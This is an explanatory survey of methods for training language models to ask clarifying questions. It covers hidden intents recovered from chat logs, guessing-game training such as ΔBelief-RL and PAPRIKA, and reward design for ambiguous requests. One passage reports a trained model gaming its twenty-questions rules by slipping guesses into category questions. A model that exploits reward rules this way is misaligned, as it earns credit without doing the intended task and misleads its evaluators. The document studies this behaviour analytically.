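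The task is still incomplete because the log contains only the details that the manager happened to mention. If the model asks about the tone, the log may not show how the simulated user should answer. An invented preference would be no more real than one in a synthetic task, and "I don't mind" may be false. It seems safest for the simulated user to leave such choices to the model and for the reward to ignore them, although the model then isn't rewarded for a question that the real manager might have welcomed.

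### Finding the messages that add something

Estimates of how common such messages are vary, mainly because researchers count different things. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat. It labelled 26.51% of all the messages, or about 36% of those after the first in a conversation, as new attempts at an earlier request with added detail or feedback. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) counted only criticism, such as corrections and complaints, and found it in 14.15% of later messages in a cleaned English part of WildChat.

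The narrower definition excludes useful material. Naous and colleagues point out that a user who finds an answer incomplete may refine the request without saying that anything was wrong. For example, "Make it suitable for new employees" may reveal something the user wanted from the start, even though it isn't a complaint.

Many complaints, however, contain no hidden detail. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, studied 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 undergraduates and catalogued how they dealt with bad answers. One student wrote "no, I don't want to ever use ifelse function in my code", a constraint the model could have learned by asking. But another wrote only "that's wrong", which gives a task builder no detail to hide. A third told the model that it had forgotten to include the density in an engineering calculation. That was the model's mistake, and asking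 about the student's preferences wouldn't have prevented it.

Automatic selection also misses a lot of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every later user message in 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. A newer model would probably do better, but a builder should still check a sample by hand.

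Users sometimes correct a request in a new conversation. Shaikh and colleagues looked at WildChat users with several conversations and found that 10.7% of sessions began by repairing or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. Finding these corrections requires a user identifier, which many datasets lack.

### What researchers have trained on logs

Most work that uses follow-up messages teaches models to give better answers, not to ask questions. Jin, Xu and colleagues had a model revise each unsatisfactory answer based on the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the revision to the original. They discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original. The method beat their baselines at following instructions and at matching individual users' preferences, which suggests that follow-up messages contain useful information despite the noise.

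But training a model to produce the revised answer straight away can also teach it to guess. If the training data pairs the office manager's first message with a French announcement, the model may learn to write French for people who want English. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer requests that had drawn negative feedback, either from scratch or by using the feedback, and trained smaller models to give those answers to the original requests. Vicuna 7B scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, when trained on answers that used feedback from WildChat, and 6.38 when trained on answers written from scratch. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the feedback lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may have made the model follow explicit instructions less closely.

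Other researchers extract intentions from logs, but usually in too little detail for clarification tasks. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-8B to list what each user wanted in *SHARECHAT*, a collection of 142,808 publicly shared conversations, and to check whether the chatbot had provided it. Three annotators reviewed 133 of these intentions and judged 96.24% correct, but this doesn't show how many the model missed. The model typically found only one or two per conversation, so they are probably broad goals rather than separate requirements. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) keeps even less detail. It tells GPT-4o to summarize the user's goal without any specifics, which a clarification task needs.

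*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) instead extracts precise, numbered goals. One of its example users asks whether a particular allergy medicine causes weight gain, then whether antihistamines in general do, and then how much weight they could lose by giving up sugar for 40 days. Someone building clarification tasks couldn't treat all three as the hidden intent behind the first question, because the last is a new question the user may not have thought of yet.

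No published work seems to use intents recovered from logs directly to train a model to ask clarifying questions. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They summarized users' goals from WildChat conversations, gave them to simulated users and hid them from the small assistant they trained with GRPO. Two judge models with access to the goal scored the quality of the assistant's responses, but asking questions earned no specific reward.

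One experiment suggests that recovered goals aren't enough by themselves. One assistant trained with an ordinary language model playing the user, and another trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant won 50.6% of comparisons with its untrained version, while the second won 58.1%. Both simulated users received goals from the logs, so the second assistant's larger gain came from how its simulated user behaved. A builder who recovers hidden details from logs may also want to train the simulated user on them.

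Shaikh and colleagues used later turns to learn when a question is needed, but not what the user would answer. They trained a model to predict from a user's message alone whether the user would next ask a follow-up or have to repair or clarify something. It scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, so the first message gives only weak clues. They then used such predictions to choose 1,740 first messages for the RIFTS benchmark. These messages could serve as visible requests, but they come with no hidden intent for a simulated user to answer from.

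### Wishes that came after the first message

The main difficulty is that a later message doesn't prove what the user wanted earlier. The office manager may have had a 300-word limit in mind all along, or decided on it after seeing how long the draft was. Ammari and colleagues connect their students' behaviour to berrypicking, an older model of searching in which each document a person finds changes what they look for next. A chatbot's draft can change what a user wants in the same way.

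If the builder treats such a reaction as a goal that existed from the start, the simulated user may behave strangely. If the hidden intent is "wants it shorter" because the logged chatbot wrote 600 words, the simulated user would still ask for cuts when a new model writes 100. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) calls this look-ahead bias. A label taken from a whole conversation partly reflects what the logged assistant did, so it can mislead when used with a different assistant. In one of the paper's examples, unhelpful answers frustrate a user, an annotator records the frustration as part of the user's character, and the simulated user then gets angry at an assistant that does everything right.

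They propose using only facts that were fixed before the conversation, or describing the user's state at each turn from what has happened so far. *MaxIM* (2026) takes the second approach with nearly 8,000 WildChat conversations and never shows the annotating model later turns. This avoids hindsight, but it can't recover a hidden detail, because an annotator given only the first message can't determine the date of the move.

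A builder therefore has to find the details in hindsight and then discard those that may not have existed yet. A practical test is whether the user could have answered a question about the detail before seeing any draft. The manager could have given the date and the language, and she knew about the landlord, but she probably couldn't have said that she would like a line about the view. This test excludes some real preferences that people recognize only when they see a draft, but questions about those are often hard to answer anyway.

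Users also change their minds, or consider a change and decide against it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models keep track of this. The researchers took 414 tasks from Laban and Hayashi's split instructions and wrote several versions of each. In one task, the user needs four bags, asks about buying two instead, and then either settles on two or goes back to four. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models when the information arrived over several turns.

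| What happens in the conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user only adds information | 55.4% |
| The user also clarifies a requirement without changing it | 51.0% |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

The models often treated a requirement as active because someone had mentioned it. A model that extracts hidden intents could make the same mistake and record both 12 May and 19 May, or a date the manager only considered. The risk is probably smaller than in the table, because an extracting model reads the whole log at once. When Chen and colleagues put everything in one message, a rejected proposal lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost only about 2 points. But their conversations were constructed, and changes of mind may be harder to spot in real ones.

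How the builder should treat a changed requirement depends on the first message. If a manager changes a date from 12 May to 19 May during the conversation, and the first message gave no date, the builder can use 12 May as the hidden detail. If the first message already said 12 May, hiding the new date would teach the model to doubt a clear instruction. That conversation is better suited to training a model to handle changes.

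### What users think but never type

Even a careful reading of a conversation log misses much of what the user wanted. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 models about their own tasks. While chatting, participants privately noted why they sent each message and how they felt about each answer. The dataset has 2,155 conversations and 10,174 recorded thoughts. MIMESIS's difficult users are also based on conversations from this dataset.

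In one conversation, a user asks for help preparing for a trip and gets a standard checklist. Their notes show that they have little experience travelling abroad and find the answer generic because it ignores the conference they are attending. Their next message only asks for a more structured breakdown. Someone building a training task from the conversation log alone would recover the user's wish for structure but miss the reason for it.

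In the same conversations, the researchers found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the thoughts but only 450 in the messages, so a method that relies on typed corrections would miss more than half of them.

Language models can't reliably fill this gap. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to infer the thoughts from the conversation, and a judge rated each guess from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched. The guesses averaged 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, even though the models could see the user's next message, if there was one, when guessing reactions. A model extracting intents is therefore likely to invent things if it goes beyond what the user typed.

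ThoughtTrace could also help with the problem of timing. Each message and thought has a timestamp, so a builder could keep the reasons a participant recorded before the first answer arrived, since the answer can't have created those. Not all of them would make good hidden details, because the most common kind of reason is a general motivation, at 36.9%. Background and constraints account for 13.1%, expectations about content for 11.5% and expectations about style for 5.0%.

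The dataset is small for training, but it could be used to check how closely intents recovered from later messages match what people had in mind at the start. It has its own distortions, since writing down a reason may make people think harder about what they want, and they can report only the thoughts they are aware of.

### Whose corrections end up in the data

Satisfied users leave no correction, and neither do many who give up. One student in Ammari and colleagues' study wanted a recent novel for young adults, and the chatbot gave a made-up title with a detailed plot. When it couldn't say where to find the book, the student asked one unrelated question and left. A builder who needs complete requests for training therefore can't assume a request was complete just because the user didn't correct it.

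The corrections also depend on which models the users were talking to. The first WildChat release contains conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, and newer models may guess some of the missing details correctly. In ThoughtTrace, which used much newer models, only about 4% of messages after the first were renewed attempts at an earlier task. The labels differ from those for WildChat, so this doesn't prove that corrections have become rarer, but a builder should check that a current model still gets the recovered details wrong.

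The need for consent limits how much data there is and whom it represents. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to the models, and Ammari and colleagues paid students up to $20 for their full chat histories. Yan and colleagues collected conversations that people had made public through share links, so their data probably over-represents conversations that went well or were entertaining.

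Privacy is a particular problem because the hidden detail is often the private part of a conversation. Software that removes names and addresses from a log would also remove the landlord's name, and the builder would have to invent a replacement. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids releasing real conversations by generating new dialogues from behaviour patterns and sample scenarios taken from logs. This protects users better but loses the requests that real people typed, which were the main reason to use logs.

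## Guessing games as practice for asking questions

In a game of twenty questions, one player thinks of a word and the other tries to guess it by asking up to 20 yes/no questions. Several research groups have trained language models on games like this, hoping that learning to find a secret word will also make a model better at finding out what a user wants.

Guessing games avoid much of the work that other hidden-intent tasks require. The hidden intent is a single word, so nobody has to invent a persona, cut details from a request or search old logs. A fairly small model can play the answerer, because it only has to say yes or no. A program can check whether the guess is right, whereas a task like writing an announcement needs a judge. The player doesn't know the word, so it needs to ask questions in every episode. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering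 in LLMs* (2026) adds that estimating how much a question will reveal takes little compute, because there are only two possible answers.

### What a question is worth

That estimate is called expected information gain. Researchers measure uncertainty about the word in bits. With *N* equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is log₂ *N*, so eight candidates make 3 bits, and each halving of the list removes one. As Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) define it in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, the expected information gain is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer. For a yes/no question with truthful answers, this is:

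$$\text{EIG} = \log_2 N - \left[\frac{k}{N}\log_2 k + \frac{N-k}{N}\log_2 (N-k)\right]$$

Here *k* is the number of candidates left after a yes, and *N* − *k* is the number left after a no. Suppose the eight candidates are apple, pear, plum, grape, carrot, onion, leek and potato.

| Question | Left after yes | Left after no | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a fruit? | 4 | 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 bit |
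| Is it a carrot? | 1 | 7 | 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits |

With eight words on the list, asking whether the word is "carrot" ends the game one time in eight and otherwise rules out only one word. A player who halves the list with each question knows the word after three questions, while one who tries the words in turn needs 4.4 on average.

Real questions don't always divide the candidates so neatly. For example, "Is it sweet?" has no clear answer for a carrot. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang et al.) therefore also measures how much of the model's belief is on candidates for which a question has no clear answer.

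Expected information gain seems to capture much of what makes a player good. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) had language models identify hidden objects and estimated how far each answer shifted a set of beliefs about the object. Games in which this gain was one standard deviation higher were expected to be 43% shorter.

A builder can also train a model directly on expected information gain. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) describes sampling several questions at each turn, scoring them by this measure, and training the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* uses the same measure as a reward in reinforcement learning, along with a reward for finding the word.

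For real requests, though, the measure has a serious gap because it treats every bit as equally important. If an office manager is equally likely to want a formal or an informal announcement, and equally likely to be moving on 12 or 19 May, a question about the tone or the date is worth 1 bit, but only a wrong date would send staff to an empty building.

### Rewarding progress towards the word

Calculating expected information gain requires a list of candidates, which an open game doesn't provide. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber et al., 2026) introduces ΔBelief-RL, which avoids the list by measuring how much each answer raises the model's own probability of the true word.

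They started with the 10,000 most common English nouns and had a language model remove the unsuitable ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash then played 32 games with each remaining word, and they dropped any word it never guessed correctly. For reinforcement learning, they picked 1,000 words that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models they were training, since GRPO needs attempts with different scores.

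The models in training were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). Qwen3-14B played the answerer. Both models first imitated Gemini's quickest wins on 341 other words, and then played for themselves with this reward at each turn:

$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + 0.1 \cdot \max\left(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1},\ 0\right) + r_{\text{penalty}}$$

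Here *b* is the probability the model assigns to the true word after turn *t*. The first term rewards every turn of a game that ends with the right word. The last term subtracts a little for each turn, more for a repeated question and most for an invalid one. If an answer raises the probability of the true word from 1% to 4%, the middle term adds 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. An answer that lowers the probability is not penalized. GRPO then compares attempts turn by turn, so a good question can earn credit even in a game the model loses.

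The middle term is closely related to expected information gain, and the two agree as long as the model's probabilities match the real odds. With the eight foods, asking whether the word is a fruit doubles the probability of the true word from 1/8 to 1/4 whatever the answer, a gain of 1 bit. Asking whether it is the carrot raises that probability to 1 in one game out of eight and to only 1/7 in the others, an average gain of 0.54 bits. Deng and colleagues' reward for customer-service questions works in nearly the same way, but uses the text of a customer's goal in place of the word.

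The table shows how often each model found the word in games with more than 400 words that it hadn't seen in training.

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3) | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Imitating winning games | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Imitation, then a reward for the outcome | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Imitation, then ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, found 14.4% of the words. The gain over outcome-only training is large, but it may not all come from the belief reward, because ΔBelief-RL also scores each turn instead of giving one score to the whole game.

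The larger model didn't depend much on the answerer it had trained with. In this test, it found 35.7% of the words with the original answerer (the paper's figures for this model vary slightly), 31.2% with Qwen3-235B and 37.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Before reinforcement learning, it found 13.3%, 17.5% and 16.5% with the same three answerers.

The model also learned to exploit the rule that the answerer ends the game as soon as a question contains the secret word, even if the question isn't a guess. The trained model lists examples in its questions, as in "Is the plant a type of fruit, such as apple, banana, orange, or grape?" That question tests a category and makes four guesses. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that this is the best strategy under their rules. The player's instructions don't mention the rule, so some of the trained model's lead over DeepSeek probably comes from having had the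 chance to discover it. The comparison with outcome-only training is fairer because that training used the same rule.

### From secret words to other tasks

Auzina and colleagues then tested their models on four tasks the models hadn't trained on. Three came from *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PAPRIKA, a training method built on ten kinds of game and puzzle. In Guess My City, the model has to find the user's home town. In Murder Mystery, it questions witnesses and examines evidence to pick a culprit from at most five suspects. In the customer-service task, it has to work out what is wrong with a product. The table gives ΔBelief-RL's lead over outcome-only training, in percentage points.

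| Task | Test cases | Lead, 1.7 billion | Lead, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess My City | 185 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Murder Mystery | 50 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Customer service | 200 | 5.1 | 11.1 |

The fourth task used STaR-GATE's format with new personas, who ask for things like a recipe or a budget. The model had three turns, and DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user and scored the final advice from 1 to 10. ΔBelief-RL scored up to 15% higher than the other methods.

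These results are encouraging because the tasks look quite different from the game. In one published conversation, a taxidermist in Mumbai wants help with a budget. The ΔBelief-RL model asks about his income and expenses, his goals for the next year or two and how much he can save. The outcome-only model still seems to be playing twenty questions, and asks whether his goal is about retirement, then whether it is about insurance.

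But the models that ΔBelief-RL beat had also practised twenty questions, either by imitation or with the outcome reward, so the tests show only that one way of training on the game carries over better than others. The researchers report no transfer scores for the original Qwen3 models, so we can't tell how much practising the game improved any of the trained models.

The simulated users also add noise. In one customer-service case, a car shakes because of a worn engine mount. The ΔBelief-RL model finds the fault with its tenth question, while the outcome-only model uses all 20 turns, mostly to ask about the car's make. Those are poor questions, but the customer makes matters worse by calling the car a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again.

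Some habits from the game carried over too. The rules of Guess My City allow open questions, such as what the city is known for, yet in the published games the trained models ask only yes/no questions. This habit can hurt performance. Hutson and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B try to identify hidden objects within 50 turns. It succeeded in 32.1% of games when it could ask only yes/no questions, and in 39.4% when it could ask anything, though it still chose yes/no questions about 94% of the time. It succeeded in 97.4% when the rules required open questions. An office manager can answer "What language should it be in?" in one word, but would find it tedious to rule out languages one by one.

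### Training on many kinds of game

A model that practises a single game may learn tricks that work only in that game. To teach more general strategies, Tajwar and colleagues used ten kinds of task, including twenty questions, Guess My City, Wordle, Minesweeper and Battleship. Llama 3.1 8B usually made 20 attempts at each training task. The team first trained it to imitate its successful attempts, then to prefer its best attempt at a task to a worse one, using about 22,500 attempts in all. Its average success rate across the ten kinds of task rose by 47% relative to its starting level.

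That figure covers kinds of task that the model had practised. To test transfer, the researchers trained the model on nine kinds of task and tested it on the tenth. The clearest gain, from a 42.25% success rate to 62.25%, came on a problem in which the model tries several options with unknown average rewards and then names the best. This problem is far from a conversation, though, since the model learns from numbers and never asks anyone a question. Other kinds of task also improved, but the gain on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, was minimal. The researchers warn that the training may not help with some tasks and may even make them harder.

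*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes training models to imitate a program that chooses questions by expected information gain. When the researchers left out one task at a time, they found no comparable transfer to the missing task. The two projects used different tasks and training methods, so it's hard to say why their results differ, but transfer between games can't be assumed.

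An outside test of the PAPRIKA model also found little improvement. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026), models could ask up to 30 yes/no questions to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities. When the models weren't given a list of the candidates, the original Llama model gained 0.35 bits of information per question and won 81% of its games, while the PAPRIKA version gained 0.40 bits and won 78%. Both differences are small for 120 games, even though PAPRIKA's training had included a version of this game.

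Letting a model reason before each question made a much bigger difference. Qwen3-8B won 8% of the same games without reasoning and 94% with it. Auzina and colleagues trained and tested their models with reasoning switched off so that whole games would fit in memory, so the gains from their training may be smaller for a model that already reasons before asking.

### A guessing game as the test

In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transfer in the opposite direction, training models on other tasks and testing them on a guessing game. They trained the models on five of the eight simulated environments in UserGym, including travel planning with missing preferences, customer service with tools, and a puzzle game called TurtleGym. They kept the other three for testing, including TelepathyGym, in which the model has to identify a hidden entity.

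InfoPO's reward doesn't need the true answer. After each reply from the user, the training program compares how likely the model's next action is with the real reply in the conversation and with "No information found" in its place. If the real reply makes the action much more likely, the question that prompted that reply gets credit. This credit counts for more when all attempts at a task end with similar scores.

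The table shows scores on two held-out environments, TelepathyGym and IntentionGym, before and after training. In IntentionGym, the model has to clarify vague requests with targeted questions. Each environment has its own scale.

| Model | TelepathyGym | IntentionGym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 0.292 | 1.254 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after InfoPO | 0.488 | 1.892 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 0.488 | 1.660 |
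| Qwen3-4B, after InfoPO | 0.542 | 1.862 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no extra training | 0.829 | 1.718 |

Training on a mixture of tasks therefore helped with both a guessing game and vague requests. Only some of the training tasks were games, so the result doesn't show that games alone would have helped with both. Gemini was far better than the small trained models at finding the hidden entity but slightly worse at clarifying requests, which suggests that the two abilities are partly separate.

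### What a guessing game leaves out

A player in twenty questions knows from the start that something is hidden. Auzina and colleagues instruct the model to find a secret word and to reply with a single question. The prompt in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also mentions a hidden target and requires one question per turn. A request like "Write an announcement about the office move" doesn't indicate that anything is hidden, and models fail on such requests mainly because they don't ask at all.

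The player also never has to decide whether to ask, because an immediate guess almost always loses. Training on guessing games therefore can't teach the model to recognize a request that is already complete.

The game has one right answer, whereas the office manager has several wishes, some more important than others and some easy to guess. Unlike a wrong guess, an announcement that meets only most of these wishes can still be useful. Auzina and colleagues recognize part of this problem, noting that rewarding belief in a single reference answer may make a model's output less varied on tasks with several good solutions. The game also ends once the model finds the word, but a model that has learned the date of the move still has to write the announcement.

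Finally, the answerer keeps replying no matter how many questions the model asks. A small penalty per turn encourages shorter games, but it doesn't simulate a user who stops replying after the third question.

The transfer tests address some of these objections. The customer-service and STaR-GATE users reply in full sentences, and a good budget has no single correct form. The STaR-GATE tasks also allow only three turns, so they favour a model that asks about important things first. The ΔBelief-RL models did better than the models they were compared with under all these conditions, which is reasonable evidence that the game can improve a model's choice of questions.

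These results don't show that the game makes a model more likely to ask questions. In the STaR-GATE tests, the prompt requires the model to reply with exactly one question and not answer the request. The customer-service prompt tells it to ask specific questions and avoid assumptions. A model that followed these prompts well but never asked a question without them would get the same scores. The games probably didn't make PAPRIKA's model ask questions all the time, since it did about as well as the original model on standard benchmarks, where most requests are complete.

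The users in these transfer tests were also language models. When Kong and colleagues replaced the simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, with the stronger GPT-4.1, their model's average score on UserGym barely changed, from 0.552 to 0.558. This makes it less likely that the model had merely adapted to one simulator. But simulated users share habits that people lack, such as replying to every question, so only tests with people can show whether the skill helps them.

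For now, games look most useful as extra practice in choosing questions, alongside tasks that begin with an ordinary request. An inexpensive way to test whether they do more is to give a game-trained model and its original version the same mix of complete and incomplete requests, without telling either to ask questions, and compare their ask rates. If the game had taught the model to notice missing information, it would ask more often than the original on the incomplete requests and still rarely ask on the complete ones.

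## One hidden intent or several valid readings

When a request has several readings, the builder must decide which results the reward will accept. Suppose that of the people who type "Work on the office announcement", 60% want a new draft, 30% want corrections to an old one and 10% want a translation. The builder can use one reading as the hidden intent in every episode and mark all other results wrong, draw one of the three readings for each episode, or accept a result that fits any of them.

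### How the choice changes what the model learns

Suppose a correct result earns a reward of 1, asking a question subtracts 0.2, and the user's answer always reveals which reading they meant. A model that guesses writes a new draft, since that is what users most often want.

| What the builder does | Guess | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a reading for each episode | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Always uses the most common reading | 1 | 0.8 |
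| Accepts any of the three readings | 1 | 0.8 |

Only the first design gives the model a reason to ask. With the other two, it learns to write a new draft immediately, which would disappoint 40% of these users.

When the builder draws the readings, asking pays if its cost *c* is less than the chance that the best guess is wrong:

$$c < 1 - p_{\max}$$

In this example, asking beats guessing as long as the penalty for a question is below 0.4. If the builder doesn't know how common each reading is and draws all three equally often, that limit rises to 0.67. With a penalty of 0.5, the model would then learn to ask, although a guess would serve real users better (0.6 against 0.5).

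With GRPO, all attempts in a group should get the same reading, as with search facets. Guessing then scores 0.2 higher than asking in 60% of groups and 0.8 lower in the other 40%, so asking is still 0.2 ahead on average. But some versions of GRPO divide each attempt's lead over the group average by the spread of scores in the group, which makes a small lead count as much as a large one. If every guess is a new draft, training then favours guessing because it scores higher in more groups. The builder can avoid this by leaving out the division or by scoring each attempt on its average reward across all the readings.

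### How one reading becomes the only correct answer

A builder may settle on the most common reading without meaning to, because people who write reference answers often don't notice the others. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) studied this with 173 questions about company filings. Each question has a default reading, which they expect a non-expert to assume, and a different intended reading. They gave five annotators the questions and the relevant passages and asked for the correct answers. The annotators gave the default answer 66% of the time and reported noticing a second defensible answer in fewer than 8% of cases.

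The choice of reference answer can greatly change a model's score. When GPT-4o answered from the passages without asking anything, 37.0% of its answers matched the default reading and 12.1% matched the intended one. A reward based on the default reading would have given the same outputs about three times as much credit as one based on the intended reading.

Part of this gap comes from how the team selected the questions. They had a model answer each question ten times without the clarifying context, and dropped the question if at least two attempts found the intended reading. The remaining intents are therefore ones that models rarely guess, and the figures don't show how often real users want them. It can also be hard to tell which reading is the default. For Meta's operating income, FinInteract's default is the figure for one business segment, though many people would probably want the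 company total.

Training only on intents that models rarely guess would create the opposite problem. If the builder removed every episode where the user wants a new draft, 75% of the remaining users would want corrections. Guessing "corrections" would earn 0.75, nearly as much as asking, but would be right for only 30% of real users.

### Readings from AmbigQA

To draw a reading for each episode, the builder needs a list of possible readings for every request. AmbigQA, from 2020, is a common source for factual questions. Its questions come from real Google searches. Annotators rewrote each ambiguous question as several precise ones, each with its own answer. For example, "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" could be about the men's team or the women's. The builder can use the original question as the visible request, one of the rewritten questions as the hidden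 intent, and the answer to that rewritten question as the reference for the reward.

At least one annotator marked 7,207 of AmbigQA's 14,042 questions as ambiguous, according to *ASQA* (2022), a later dataset based on them. Each of those 7,207 questions has between 2 and 46 readings. AmbigQA doesn't record how common each reading is, so builders usually treat them all as equally likely.

Some of the readings are implausible. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found enough of these to add a filter that kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the annotators about whether it was ambiguous. The paper then removed some of the clear questions, leaving 1,776 questions for training.

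Other questions have several answers but only one reading. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if two of its valid answers can't both be true under the same reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this definition, because Tbilisi and Atlanta are the capitals of different places. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. The team relabelled 1,679 AmbigQA questions and found 206 with compatible answers that earlier work had treated as ambiguous.

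If a builder treats Rome and Italy as separate hidden intents, the model loses reward for a correct answer and learns to ask whether the user means the city or the country. Merging compatible answers prevents this, but they aren't always equally useful. Someone who wants to visit the oldest bristlecone pine needs to know which mountain it is on, not just which country. Checking whether answers contradict each other also works less well for writing tasks. A formal announcement doesn't contradict an informal one, yet the office manager may accept only one of them.

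### Giving each reading its own user

In their 2024 work on simulated conversations, Zhang and colleagues created one simulated user for each annotated answer to a question. A model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each user replied to each clarifying question, and a model then gave that user a final answer. The score is the share of the *k* users who got the answer they expected:

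$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

A reply's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer is the same for everyone, so if three users expect different answers, it scores at most 1/3. A good clarifying question can score 1 because it lets each user get a different answer. The model was then trained to prefer higher-scoring replies, with ties going to the direct answer.

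Before this preference training, they fine-tuned the models on clarifying questions that GPT-4 had written for 8,800 queries. Half of these drew on the answers AmbigQA's annotators had listed. The other half drew on the different answers Llama 2 gave when it attempted the same query repeatedly. This is an easy way to find possible readings, though some of the differences may be errors. Models trained on both halves did better than those trained on either alone.

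The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions from AmbigQA. F1 measures how closely the model's answers match the full set of expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, by imitation | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, then ordinary preference training | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
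| Always ask, then preferences from simulated users | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Ask or answer, then preferences from simulated users | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring clarifying questions by what happened afterwards worked better than ordinary preference training for all three models. But finding the right reading explains only part of the gains. The best Llama 2 model improved on answering directly by 11.4 points on ambiguous questions and by 12.9 on questions with a single annotated answer, where there should have been nothing to clarify.

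The simulated users may explain some of this, because they were given the expected answer rather than the intended reading of the question. If the model asks whether a person was a politician or an actor, the reply narrows down the answer even when the question has only one reading. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still contain smaller hints. It seems safer to give the simulated user AmbigQA's rewritten question and use the answer only for scoring, as Berant and colleagues do.

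Berant and colleagues also average over readings, but they do it to avoid teaching the model to guess. A guess can earn a high reward by luck, so the conversations with the highest rewards may include lucky guesses. They first find which sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, does best on average across a question's readings, and then train only on conversations that follow that sequence.

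### One intent, many acceptable results

Drawing a single hidden intent doesn't mean that only one result can be correct. An office manager who wants a new draft in French would be happy with many different texts. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, describe a request in these terms. *H* is the set of all results that meet the stated requirements, and *H\** is the set the user would accept. The request is ambiguous if *H* contains everything in *H\** and more:

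$$H \supset H^*$$

For a programming request, *H* might be the set of programs that do what the message describes, and *H\** the set of those that also pass hidden tests. Each answer from the user adds a requirement and shrinks *H*. The model can stop asking once every program left in *H* is also in *H\**, even if thousands remain.

This suggests a way to combine the designs, in which the builder draws one reading for each episode and rewards any result that fits it. Tests check the fit for programs, and a list of checks can do the same for announcements. A single reference text can't, because a good announcement may share little of its wording. Auzina and colleagues leave open whether ΔBelief-RL, which relies on one reference answer, works for more subjective tasks.

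*A²Search* (2025) argues that, even for factual questions, datasets with one reference answer give the wrong training signal when several answers are valid. Its method automatically collects alternative answers, checks them against evidence and rewards the model for matching the whole set. This avoids penalizing valid answers, but it gives the model no reason to find out which one a particular user wanted.

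Kobalczyk and colleagues also use the set *H* to choose questions, without training. A model writes several possible solutions and several questions, then asks the question whose answers would divide the solutions most evenly. They treat all solutions as equally likely because a model's preferences may not match the user's. This can waste a question when some readings are much more common than others. If the three readings of the announcement request were equally likely, "Do you want a new draft?" and "Do you want a translation?" would each provide 0.92 bits of information. With the real shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the first provides 0.97 bits and the second 0.47.

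### When telling readings apart doesn't help

A clarifying question that separates two readings is useless if both readings lead to the same result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method therefore estimates how much an answer would improve the result. They tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Each question comes with several conditions, any of which can be the simulated user's hidden intent.

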